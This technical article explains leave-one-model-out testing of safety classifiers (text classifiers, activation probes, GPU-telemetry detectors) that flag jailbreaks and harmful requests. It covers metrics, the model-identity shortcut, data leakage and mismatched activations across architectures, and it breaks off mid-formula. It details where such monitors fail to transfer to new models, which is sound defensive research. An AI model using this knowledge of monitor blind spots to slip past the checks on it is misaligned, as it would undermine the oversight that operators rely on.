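# Leave-one-model-out testing of safety classifiers across model architectures

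## What a leave-one-model-out test measures, and when it is needed

A safety classifier is a program that scores a prompt, a response or some trace of a language model's computation for harm, and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Companies that serve language models use these classifiers to catch jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals), requests for weapons instructions and other misuse. A leave-one-model-out test estimates how well a classifier will work on a language model when none of the classifier's training data came from that model.

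Suppose a team has a classifier that works on five models and wants to use it on a sixth, for which nobody has labelled any data. Its existing accuracy figures are of limited help, because they come from the same five models that supplied the training examples. The team can simulate the situation by training a classifier on four of the models, testing it on the fifth, and repeating until each of the five has been held out once. The language model that the classifier monitors is called the *monitored model*, to distinguish it from the classifier, which is often a language model too.

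### What a new model changes

How badly a sixth model upsets the classifier depends mostly on what the classifier reads.

The simplest kind of safety classifier reads text. One example is Llama Guard, a series of Llama models that Meta fine-tuned to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Every monitored model produces text, so a classifier like this will run on a new one without modification. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson et al., 2025) notes that an operator can also update it independently of the monitored model. If the classifier reads only prompts, a new model changes little, since users type much the same things. A new model matters more if the classifier reads responses, because models differ in how they refuse, hedge and lay out an answer.

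In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested a set of text classifiers on responses from ten models. They reported F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful responses caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Llama Guard 3 scored 60.0 on responses from Llama 2 and 91.2 on responses from Starling. Some of that difference may be unrelated to style, because F1 tends to fall when harmful cases are rare. Most of the classifiers scored lowest on Llama 2's responses, as one would expect with a model that seldom complied with harmful requests. But She and colleagues measured how often a classifier's verdict flips when harmless retrieved documents are added to its input, and found that this rate also depended on the responding model.

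An *internals-based classifier* takes as input the monitored model's activations (the numbers its layers pass along), attention maps (how strongly each token draws on earlier ones) or token probabilities. The usual version is a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of activations. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about bioweapons. The probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model and added almost no computation.

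A probe's weights apply to particular positions inside one model. Another model may have a different number of positions, and even if the number matches, there is no reason to expect the same position to do the same job. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) showed this for attention heads. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so their heads can be paired by index. *LEMON* computed a known hallucination signal at every head in both models for the same hallucinated token and found a correlation of 0.04 across the pairs. A classifier that relied on those indices would run on the second model without an error, but its scores would be close to noise.

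A *telemetry-based classifier* reads physical or low-level signals from the hardware. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) lists nine counters that NVIDIA GPUs have offered for several generations, among them power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. That work tries to spot hidden training runs, which is a different target from harm. For harm, there is the system of Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteScan*. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks ("experts"), and it counts the GPU threads that each expert receives while the model processes a prompt. With *L* expert layers and *E*<sub>l</sub> experts in layer *l*, each request yields

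$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} E_l + 4L$$

numbers: one load per expert and four summary statistics per layer. A model with 16 layers of 64 experts gives 1,088 numbers, while one with 24 layers of 32 gives 864, so a detector fitted to the first cannot even accept input from the second. A model without experts offers nothing to count.

These examples mix differences in architecture, model family and serving setup. *Architecture* is the design of a model's computation, such as its layers, its type of attention and its use of experts. A *model family* is a set of models from one developer's line that share a design, training data or weights, such as the 7B and 13B sizes of Llama 2. The *runtime* is the software that executes the model: the inference engine, the low-level GPU programs known as kernels, the numerical precision, the batching of requests, and the chat template that wraps each message in markup.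 Hardware and runtime together make up the *serving setup*. The serving setup can affect nearly all the input to a telemetry-based classifier, though it hardly affects the input to a text classifier, so a test in which every model ran on one setup leaves other setups untested.

### The procedure

Let there be *K* monitored models, and let *D*<sub>k</sub> be the labelled data from model *k*. For each *k*, the team trains a classifier *f*<sub>−k</sub> on the data of all the other models and computes a metric *M* on the model it left out:

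$$R_k = M\left(f_{-k},\, D_k\right), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Each round is called a *fold*, and the test produces one result for each of the *K* monitored models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues ran this test with six models (two each from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 lines), training on five and testing on the one left out in each fold.

The *f*<sub>−k</sub> are *K* different classifiers, and the team will probably deploy none of them. It will train a final one on all *K* models. The results therefore measure the training procedure when it uses one fewer model than the final classifier gets, which should make them slightly pessimistic. But the next model to arrive is likely to be newer than any in the pool, which would make them optimistic. The team can't tell from the *K* results which effect is larger.

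A buyer can test a ready-made text classifier on responses from each model without retraining it, as Liu and colleagues did. The result for a given model counts as a leave-one-model-out result only if the vendor's training data contained no responses from that model, which the buyer often cannot check.

### Reading the score

The metric *M* is usually one of two measures. Both can be illustrated with a toy fold in which the classifier gives four harmful cases from the left-out model scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

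With an alarm threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four harmful cases, a *true-positive rate* of 75%, and one of the five harmless cases, a *false-positive rate* of 20%. *AUROC* does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here the harmful case scores higher in 17 of the 20 harmful–harmless pairs (5 + 5 + 4 + 3), so the AUROC is 0.85.

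Suppose the scores for the sixth model are all halved. Their ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.85, but the highest score is now 0.45, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

Even without such a shift, a classifier with a respectable AUROC can detect very few harmful prompts at the low false-positive rates operators can tolerate. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports an example with ShieldGemma, a text classifier from Google. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.99 and caught 80–95% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. When they came from XSTest, whose harmless prompts are written to sound dangerous, its AUROC fell to 0.76–0.86 and its detection rate to 15–31%. Another text classifier, WildGuard, kept its detection rate above 97% on the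 same material.

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by measuring the area under the ROC curve only over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. For a leave-one-model-out test, the simplest remedy is to report both the AUROC and the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate for each fold.

### How it differs from other holdouts

Most published results come from a random split. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a typical example, uses a small neural network that reads 4,096 activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and divides the labelled prompts 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets. This is a sound way to test whether that model's activations carry a signal of harm, but it gives no information about any other model. Pooling data from several models and then splitting at random does not fix this, because every model appears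 in both the training and test sets, and the classifier can score better by recognising which model an example came from.

We know more about how much a random split overstates a classifier's performance on unseen datasets than on unseen models. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts and trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Random five-fold cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, while leaving out one whole dataset at a time gave 0.912. Across four monitored models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The gap is calculated with the formula above, using datasets in place of models. But each probe was trained and tested on a single monitored model, so the size of the gap does not carry over to unseen models. The results do show that the choice of what to leave out can affect the measured score more than most improvements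 to the classifier.

Another common design holds out types of attack. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and kept some kinds of attack for the final test only. The probe they selected missed 8.6% of plain, short attack prompts. Of the kinds not used in training, it missed 2.4% of prompts with publicly known jailbreaks and 42.5% of those that another model had rewritten as stories, so novelty alone did not predict failure. Lv and colleagues also held out datasets and jailbreak methods, and gave separate results for each pairing of model and GPU. All of these results concern new prompts on a familiar model, so a classifier could do well on every one of these tests and still fail on a new model.

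The leave-one-model-out test borrows its design from domain generalisation, the branch of machine learning that trains on data from several sources, or domains, and tries to predict well on a source absent from training. The domains might be hospitals, or photographs and sketches of the same objects. The usual reference is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain, trained on the rest, and repeated this for every domain in seven image collections. They mainly standardised the protocol rather than inventing it. They credit the problem to work from 2011 and 2013, and the earlier papers they compare against already gave results for each domain.

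One of those collections, VLCS, shows why the *K* results should stay separate. Ordinary training on the pooled domains reached an average accuracy of 77.4%, but the four individual results were 97.6%, 63.3%, 72.2% and 76.4%. Someone about to deploy on a fifth domain would want to know that accuracy was as low as 63.3% on one of the four.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also describe leave-one-domain-out cross-validation for choosing a classifier's settings. The developer trains with each training domain left out in turn, picks the settings with the best average score on the left-out domains, and retrains on all the training domains. This is separate from using the rotation as a test. Once a team has chosen settings by their score on a left-out model, that model no longer counts as unseen.

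They also state that this average assumes the training and test domains are drawn from one "meta-distribution" over domains. That is a strong assumption for language models, because developers copy one another's designs, each generation departs from the last, and a team's five models are usually the five it happened to have. The test is still better than a random split, but it estimates performance on a sixth model *similar* to those five, and the team has to judge on other grounds how similar the real one will be.

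### One general classifier, or a new fit for each model

The test is worth running when one classifier has to work on many models, or on models that do not exist yet. This applies to a vendor of text classifiers, to a cloud company that hosts whatever models its customers upload, and possibly to an outside auditor. Lv and colleagues imagine a regulator who receives only telemetry, but they assume the regulator also has labelled traces from controlled runs. Without those traces, the regulator would need evidence that a detector carries over from one model to another.

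By contrast, the probes of Kramár and colleagues do not need a leave-one-model-out test. Google runs the monitored model, can read its activations, has the labelled prompts, and uses the probe only on that model. When a new Gemini comes out, the team can fit a new probe. No decision depends on whether the old probe would have worked on Llama or Qwen, so it is more useful to test on new attacks and long inputs.

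How much work refitting takes depends largely on what the labels describe. If they describe prompts ("this asks for bioweapons information"), they remain valid for every model. Refitting then means running the same prompts through the new model, saving the activations and training a small classifier. This is usually a small job, though Kramár and colleagues found that including very long inputs raised training costs 22-fold. If the labels describe what the model did, such as whether it hallucinated or whether a jailbreak succeeded, each new model needs fresh ones. Bar-Shalom and colleagues' hallucination benchmark had labels for only some of their six models, so they had to label the remaining responses with another language model. They say they built a monitor that transfers to avoid repeating this labeling at every release.

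The same paper's monitor also performed better on a left-out model after being adapted with a small number of labelled examples from it. A team that is free to refit should therefore also fit a second classifier to part of the left-out model's data and score it on the rest. If the refitted classifier is far better and labels are cheap, the general one is a stopgap for the days between a model's release and its first labelled data. If the two perform similarly, the team can skip the labelling.

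## Choosing what to hold out and keeping the folds clean

Leave-one-model-out results apply to models that are about as unfamiliar to the classifier as the held-out ones. If every held-out model had a close relative in the training data, the results cover only new models that also have a close relative there. A team should therefore write down the claim it wants to make before choosing the unit to hold out.

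| Held-out unit | What may stay in training | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuned variant | Its parent model | The classifier still works after someone fine-tunes a model it knows |
| Another size | Other sizes from the same family | It works across the sizes of a known family |
| A whole family | Other families with a similar design | It works on a new developer's model of a familiar design |
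| A type of architecture | Models of other types only | It works on a design unlike any in training |
| All models released after a date | Everything older | It would have worked on the models that came next |

In the fourth row, a *dense* model runs every token through all of its weights, unlike a mixture-of-experts model. A *state-space* model replaces attention with a fixed-size summary that it updates with each token. A *hybrid* combines attention and state-space layers.

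The table's rows run from the narrowest claim to the broadest, which is not always the order of difficulty. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a text classifier to recognise which model had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time with five chat models from different developers, where guessing gives 20%, and 59.8% of the time with four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing gives 25%. Those results fit the table's order. But it also distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from the chat version 96.8% of the time, so models can produce different text even when they share an architecture and one started from the other's weights. Turning a base model into a chat model is about as heavy as fine-tuning gets, and a customer's fine-tune on medical questions will usually change the text much less.

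For a linear probe, size is the bigger step, because a fine-tuned variant keeps its parent's layers and width and another size usually doesn't.

Running the same model with different sampling settings does not produce a new unit to hold out. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which of five temperatures had produced a Llama-3.1-8B response only 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

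Holding out a family means removing it from everything used to build the classifier. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) gives an example from outside safety, testing a system that proposes improvements to language models. To test it on an unseen family, the researchers removed every Qwen3 record from the system's training data and from the data behind a second component that the training relied on. In a safety classifier, the overlooked component may be the base model. Llama Guard is a fine-tuned Llama, so removing Llama models from its fine-tuning data would not make them a fully unseen family.

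A split by release date comes closest to what the team will face, because the later models are the mix of siblings and new designs that developers actually released. It gives one round instead of a rotation, although a team with a long enough record can move the date forward and repeat the test. The cut-off also has to apply to the classifier's design. If someone chose its features after seeing how they performed on the newest models, those models no longer count as held out.

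### Counting independent folds

Suppose a team has eight models from four families. The names are invented.

| Model | Family | Type | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster-8B | Aster | Dense | |
| Aster-70B | Aster | Dense | |
| Aster-8B-Med | Aster | Dense | Fine-tuned from Aster-8B |
| Birch-7B | Birch | Dense | |
| Birch-30B | Birch | Mixture-of-experts | |
| Cedar-12B | Cedar | Dense | |
| Cedar-12B-R | Cedar | Dense | Cedar-12B fine-tuned on answers from Birch-30B |
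| Dune-9B | Dune | Hybrid | |

Holding out one model at a time gives eight folds. But when Aster-8B-Med is the test model, its parent is in the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works on unrelated models. Keeping each fine-tuned variant with its parent leaves six groups, and keeping whole families together leaves four.

Cedar-12B-R also learned from Birch-30B, so by *lineage* (descent through fine-tuning, pruning, merging or distillation) the Birch and Cedar families form one group of four models. That leaves three groups: Aster, Birch–Cedar and Dune. The team still gets eight results, one per model, but from only three independent rounds, so any average over them is much less certain.

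The last link, training on another model's text, matters for a classifier that reads responses, because Sun and colleagues found that a model trained this way can inherit many of the other model's habits. It probably matters less for a probe, since copying a model's answers does not make the two models' activations align. Developers of closed models rarely publish this sort of history. When it is missing, the team can train a classifier to tell the models apart, as Sun and colleagues did, and treat two models as relatives if the classifier keeps confusing them.

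The pool also can't support a strong claim about architecture. Dune-9B is the only hybrid and the only Dune model, so a bad result on it could come from its architecture or its model family. Birch-30B is the only mixture-of-experts model. If the team holds out only Birch-30B, its relative Birch-7B stays in training. If they also remove all its relatives, only the three Aster models and Dune-9B are left to train on.

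That last problem affects every strict holdout, because removing relatives also shrinks the training data, which lowers the score by itself. To separate the effect of losing relatives from the effect of having less data for Aster-8B, the team can train one classifier on the five models from other families and a second on the other two Aster models plus any three of those five. Both classifiers train on five models, so with equal numbers of cases, the difference between their scores on Aster-8B is mostly the benefit of having relatives in training.

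Published tests do not always remove models related to the held-out one from the training set. In the six-model rotation of Bar-Shalom and colleagues, the training set always included another model from the same line as the held-out model. This makes the rotation a fair test of the claim in the second row of the first table, but a weak test of the claim in the third row.

Some evidence suggests that text detectors have more trouble telling related models apart. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested detectors on conversations in which a different model replaces the one the user was promised. A neural detector detected the switch in 54% of cases when Claude Haiku replaced Claude Sonnet, and in 72% when DeepSeek replaced Sonnet. A simpler detector based on short runs of words and characters caught about 45% of the switches to DeepSeek when its training data included DeepSeek's text, and 21%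 when it did not. These detectors look for substitution rather than harm, so the figures don't transfer to safety classifiers, but the last two show that leaving one model out of training can roughly halve a detector's detection rate.

### The model-identity shortcut

Models are easy to tell apart, and they differ in how often they do harmful things. A classifier trained on several models can therefore score well by recognising the model instead of detecting the harm (the *model-identity shortcut*).

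Take two models with 100 cases each. Model A is harmful in 60 of them and model B in 10. Consider a useless classifier that gives every case from A a score of 1 and every case from B a score of 0. There are 70 harmful and 130 harmless cases, which make 9,100 harmful–harmless pairs:

- In 60 × 90 = 5,400 pairs, the harmful case comes from A and the harmless one from B, so the harmful case scores higher.
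- In 60 × 40 + 10 × 90 = 3,300 pairs, both cases come from the same model, so they tie and count as half.
- In the other 10 × 40 = 400 pairs, the harmless case scores higher.

The pooled AUROC is (5,400 + 1,650) / 9,100, or about 0.77. Within each model every score is the same, so the AUROC there is exactly 0.5. With equal numbers of cases and harm rates *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, where A has the higher rate, the general formula is

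$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\,(p_A + p_B)\,(2 - p_A - p_B)}.$$

The shortcut is worth nothing when the two rates are equal, and its value grows as they move apart.

In a medical example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from a third system in Indiana. Another network correctly identified the source hospital system for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

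Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the pneumonia rate at each source. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with pneumonia in 5% of the total. When both sources had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When one source had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the score on the pooled test set rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. The cohorts were built to differ only in how the cases were divided between hospitals, so this is good evidence that the uneven rates caused the inflated score.

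A safety team can copy the fix by sampling its training data so that each model has the same harm rate. Removing the cues that identify each model is harder. When Sun and colleagues asked four models for short answers, their classifier still recognised which model wrote them 93.0% of the time. Accuracy was 91.4% when they asked for plain text without formatting, and it stayed above 90% when another model paraphrased the answers.

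Holding out a model exposes a classifier that relies only on the shortcut, as long as the team computes the AUROC separately for each held-out model. Pooling the held-out scores can inflate the AUROC again, for instance if a classifier gives high scores to everything from a model that resembles a harmful one. Pooling can also make the AUROC too low. Suppose a classifier learns only the harm rate of its training data and outputs that rate as its score. When A is held out, the classifier trains on B and gives every case from A a score of 0.1, which is B's harm rate. When B is held out, it gives every case from B a score of 0.6, which is A's. All of B's cases now outrank all of A's, and the pooled AUROC is 0.23. The AUROC within each model is 0.5, which is correct because the classifier cannot tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

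### What leaving out whole datasets revealed

Fomin's work, described earlier, is the most thorough study of this kind of shortcut in safety classifiers. It holds out datasets rather than models and includes a serious attempt at remedies.

The 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two of the datasets, Gandalf and Mosscap, consist of attempts to extract a password under the same system prompt. Fomin merged them, much as related models are grouped into one fold, which left 17 folds. Six of the 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. A probe can label the prompts in those eleven folds correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from.

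The official test sets that six of the datasets supply did not reveal the gap between ordinary cross-validation and held-out datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B they gave an AUROC of 0.997, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. The gap appeared on all four monitored models:

| Monitored model | Cross-validation AUROC | Held-out AUROC | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
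| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Results vary widely around the averages. With the alarm threshold at 0.5, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. So a probe can catch nearly all the attacks in a dataset on one monitored model and none on another, even when the team fits a new probe for each model. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reran the protocol with 29 datasets and found that accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 across the folds of ordinary cross-validation.

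To test whether the probes could be recognising datasets, Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time on the raw activations that the main probe used, and 96.6% of the time on features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a much longer list of mostly inactive features, each meant to represent one concept.

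Fomin then tried seven remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in held-out score (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against an adversary that tries to name the dataset | +0.4, unstable between runs |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each prompt by the inverse of its dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
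| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Set the features identified as shortcuts to zero | +0.7 |

None of them came close to closing an eight-point gap. The second, which removed the directions that identify datasets, is the most instructive. Removing 16 random directions instead made almost no difference, so the loss came from the directions that identify datasets. Those directions also held 9.2% of the length of the probe's weights, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance. It seems that some of the activations that identify the dataset also carry information about harm, so removing them loses some of that information. The effect on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one to a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent.

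Fomin explicitly declines to claim that dataset shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting the 14 features identified as shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features took their place. The balancing result is less discouraging than it looks, because nobody can balance a dataset that contains only attacks. A team with eight models, however, can run the same prompts through all of them and choose cases so that the harm rates match.

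Fomin also held out whole categories of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests and produce similar activations in the model. Accuracy on the two was 71.1% when each was held out alone and 44.6% when both were held out together, so part of the higher figure came from training on the other, similar dataset. Leaving a sibling of the held-out model in training could raise accuracy in the same way, although I know of no equally direct measurement of this for safety classifiers.

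### How the held-out model leaks into training

Teams usually run the same prompts through every model, which makes the models comparable. But a classifier tested on a held-out model has then already been trained on the test prompts. If the labels describe prompts, it has been trained on the test labels too. Holding out prompts along with the model ensures that both are new to the classifier at test time.

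Exact matching is not enough to keep training and test prompts separate. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) kept paired and templated versions of a prompt, such as the safe and unsafe twins in XSTest, on the same side of their split. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) split transcripts of AI agents using tools. They kept transcripts with the same scenario and user request together, and if a transcript appeared in several benchmarks, they put every copy on the same side. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had an exact copy in another dataset, all of them benign, and wrote that holding out datasets eliminates this leak. That seems wrong, since the copy in the other dataset stays in training. Removing duplicates would probably lower the held-out score, and Fomin expects it to widen the gap.

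**Different annotators.** Suppose human annotators labelled model A's responses and a language model labelled B's. If the humans are stricter and mark 45% of responses as harmful while the language model marks 25%, a score based only on which model wrote the response gets a pooled AUROC of 0.61 by the formula above, even if A and B behave identically. If a third annotator labels the held-out model's responses, some of the classifier's apparent errors will be disagreements about what counts as harm.

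Jiao and Anderson's results probably reflect differences in labelling rules as well as in transcripts, because each of their six benchmarks follows its own safety policy. Their best classifier built on Qwen3-4B had an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe cases) of 86.2 when all six benchmarks contributed training data, and 65.7 when the test benchmark contributed none. On one benchmark, TraceSafe, it fell from 86.5 to 48.3. Each held-out benchmark introduced both new kinds of transcript and new labelling rules, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. A team that builds its own data can avoid this problem by using the same instructions and the same group of annotators for all models, and by hiding the models' names from the annotators.

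**Tuning on the held-out model.** Every classifier has settings, such as the layer a probe reads or the number of training passes. Choosing them by the score on the held-out model inflates that score. Fomin's layer comparison on Llama-3.1-8B shows how much scores can depend on such a choice. Reading the final layer at the last token of the user's message caught 42.8% of HarmBench and 71.4% of LLMail, a set of email attacks. Reading it at the last token of the whole prompt caught 65.0% and 29.1%. Someone who picked the better position for each dataset after seeing the results would report 65.0% and 71.4%, but neither position achieves both. Fomin did not do that, but did choose one layer and position for each of the Gemma and Qwen models by their average held-out score, so those scores are probably slightly too high.

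An ordinary validation set, drawn at random from the training models, avoids this leak but tends to favour the wrong settings. In Sim and Park's tests on nine models, the best single-layer probe scored 0.941 when training and test prompts came from the same benchmarks, compared with 0.911 for a simpler method based on the average activations of each class. When the test benchmark was held out, the probe scored 0.842 and the simpler method 0.889. A random validation set would have favoured the probe, even though it did worse on the unseen benchmark.

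The better solution is to choose settings with a second rotation inside the first, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe. For each held-out benchmark, Jiao and Anderson chose the configuration by running five inner rounds on the other five benchmarks, leaving out a different one each time. They then fitted the classifier on all five, about 7,900 transcripts, and scored it on the sixth. The sixth benchmark had no influence on any choice, and the inner rounds, like the outer one, tested the classifier on a benchmark it had not been trained on.

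Many classifiers first rescale their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the held-out model's cases are used to compute those numbers, the classifier contains information about that model that it should not have.

Suppose a feature averages 0 on harmless cases and 2 on harmful ones in the training models. With equal numbers of each, the mean is 1, and the classifier flags anything above it. On a new model, the averages are 3 and 5, so the classifier flags nearly everything if it still uses the training mean. It separates the two groups perfectly if it uses the mean of the test cases instead, which is 4 when half are harmful. But that result depends on the mix of test cases. In live traffic with one harmful case in a thousand, the mean would be about 3, and the classifier would flag roughly half the harmless cases.

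Jiao and Anderson fitted their scaling on the training transcripts only. Using unlabelled traffic from the new model can be legitimate if the team will have it before switching the classifier on. The team should then compute the scaling from a separate batch with a realistic share of harmful cases, and report the result as that of a classifier adapted to the new model.

### The procedure step by step

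The following algorithm closes all four leaks. *D*<sub>k,q</sub> stands for the cases from model *k* on prompt block *q*.

1. Write down the claim and choose the held-out unit. Trace each model's lineage and put relatives in the same group, as strictly as the claim requires.
2. Cluster duplicate, paraphrased and templated prompts, and divide the clusters into blocks. Use the same blocks for every model.
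3. Label all cases by one procedure, with the model's name hidden. Record the harm rate of each model.
4. Pick a group *g* and a prompt block *q*. Set aside everything from *g* and everything on *q*. The training pool is

$$T_{g,q} = \bigcup_{k \notin g,\; r \neq q} D_{k,r}.$$

5. For each candidate setting, run the inner loop. Leave out each remaining group in turn, together with one of the remaining prompt blocks. Sample the other cases to even out the harm rates, fit the scaling and the classifier on them, and score the left-out group on the left-out block.
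6. Choose the setting with the best average in the inner loop. Refit the scaling and the classifier on all of *T*<sub>g,q</sub>, again with even harm rates.
7. Score *D*<sub>k,q</sub> once for each model *k* in *g*, and compute the metrics for each model separately.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 for every group and every block. Average each model's results over the blocks, and keep the models apart.
9. To build the classifier for deployment, run the inner loop once more over all groups, choose the setting, and train on everything.

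Step 4 discards two sets of usable cases, those from *g* on other blocks and those from other models on block *q*. The team can also score the first set with no extra work. To measure the leak from shared prompts, the team can compare the classifier's score on *D*<sub>k,q</sub> with that of a second classifier trained on the same number of cases from the same models, but with block *q* included.

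With *G* groups, *Q* prompt blocks and *S* candidate settings, the procedure trains

$$G\,Q\,\bigl(S\,(G-1) + 1\bigr)$$

classifiers before step 9. For the invented pool with four families, five blocks and 20 settings, that is 1,220. Linear probes on saved activations make this affordable, since Fomin reports that a fold takes minutes. For a text classifier that needs hours of fine-tuning, it is out of the question.

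Such a team can fix the settings in advance from earlier work on other models, which removes the inner loop and brings the number down to 20. Fixing the settings also makes sense when grouping models by lineage leaves only three groups. The inner loop would train on one group and score on another, and two comparisons are too few to choose among 20 settings.

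## Making inputs comparable across architectures, and what the tests have found

Testing an internals-based classifier with the procedure above first requires converting every model's internals into inputs of the same shape, in which each position means roughly the same thing across models.

### Why internals do not line up

The obvious obstacle is that models differ in shape. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers with 40 attention heads each, and Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers with 16 each. The number of activations per layer (the model's *width*) also differs. Tokenisers, which split text into the units a model processes, differ too. Llama 2 splits "Wednesday" into three tokens and Mistral-7B keeps it whole, so the same word can have different token positions in two models given the same sentence.

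Pairing attention heads by index fails even for two models of the same shape, as the comparison of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B showed. The reason is simple. Within a layer, head *h* applies its attention map *A*<sup>h</sup> to a set of values *V*<sup>h</sup> and multiplies the result by its own block of output weights *W*<sup>h</sup>. The layer then adds up the heads:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{h}\,V^{h}\,W^{h}.$$

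A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so nothing in training pushes a given job into head 3 rather than head 17. The correlation of 0.04 given earlier was for a single hallucinated word. Across 104 words that both models hallucinated, Bar-Shalom and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 and a maximum of 0.19. Layers do have a fixed order, but layer 20 is halfway through a 40-layer model and more than two-thirds of the way through a 28-layer one.

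Similarly, two models can represent the same concept along different directions in their activations. If model A represents harm along its first coordinate and model B along its second, a probe fitted to A has weights (1, 0). On B it uses the wrong coordinate and scores at chance, although a probe with weights (0, 1) would separate B's cases perfectly. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared the weights of probes fitted to responses in Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4. The cosine similarity between any two sets of weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was below 0.02 in absolute value, about the same as for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Yet the Mistral and Llama probes had AUROCs of 0.942 and 1.000 on their own models.

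### Ways to convert them

**Padding.** The crudest fix is to add zeros to the shorter vectors until all have the same length. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used this as a baseline for LEMON. They took each model's activations at layer 24, padded them to 5,120 numbers, compressed those to 128 and fitted a logistic regression. On held-out models, its mean AUROC was 0.514 for hallucinations and 0.472 for jailbreaks. Padding does not make the same coordinate represent the same thing in different models. Using the same layer number for every model adds to the mismatch, because layer 24 is 60% of the way through Llama-2-13B and 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B.

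Activations do carry a safety signal. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) trained a separate linear probe on each of six models and got AUROCs between 0.972 and 0.993. Probes can fail to transfer even without zero-padding. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth and so need no padding, and the probes scored at chance. Neither test used LEMON's data, but together they make mismatched coordinates the likely cause of its baseline's failure.

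**Matching layers and heads.** Layers are usually matched by relative depth. Layer ℓ of a model with *L*<sub>s</sub> layers goes with layer

$$\left\lfloor \ell \cdot \frac{L_t}{L_s} \right\rfloor$$

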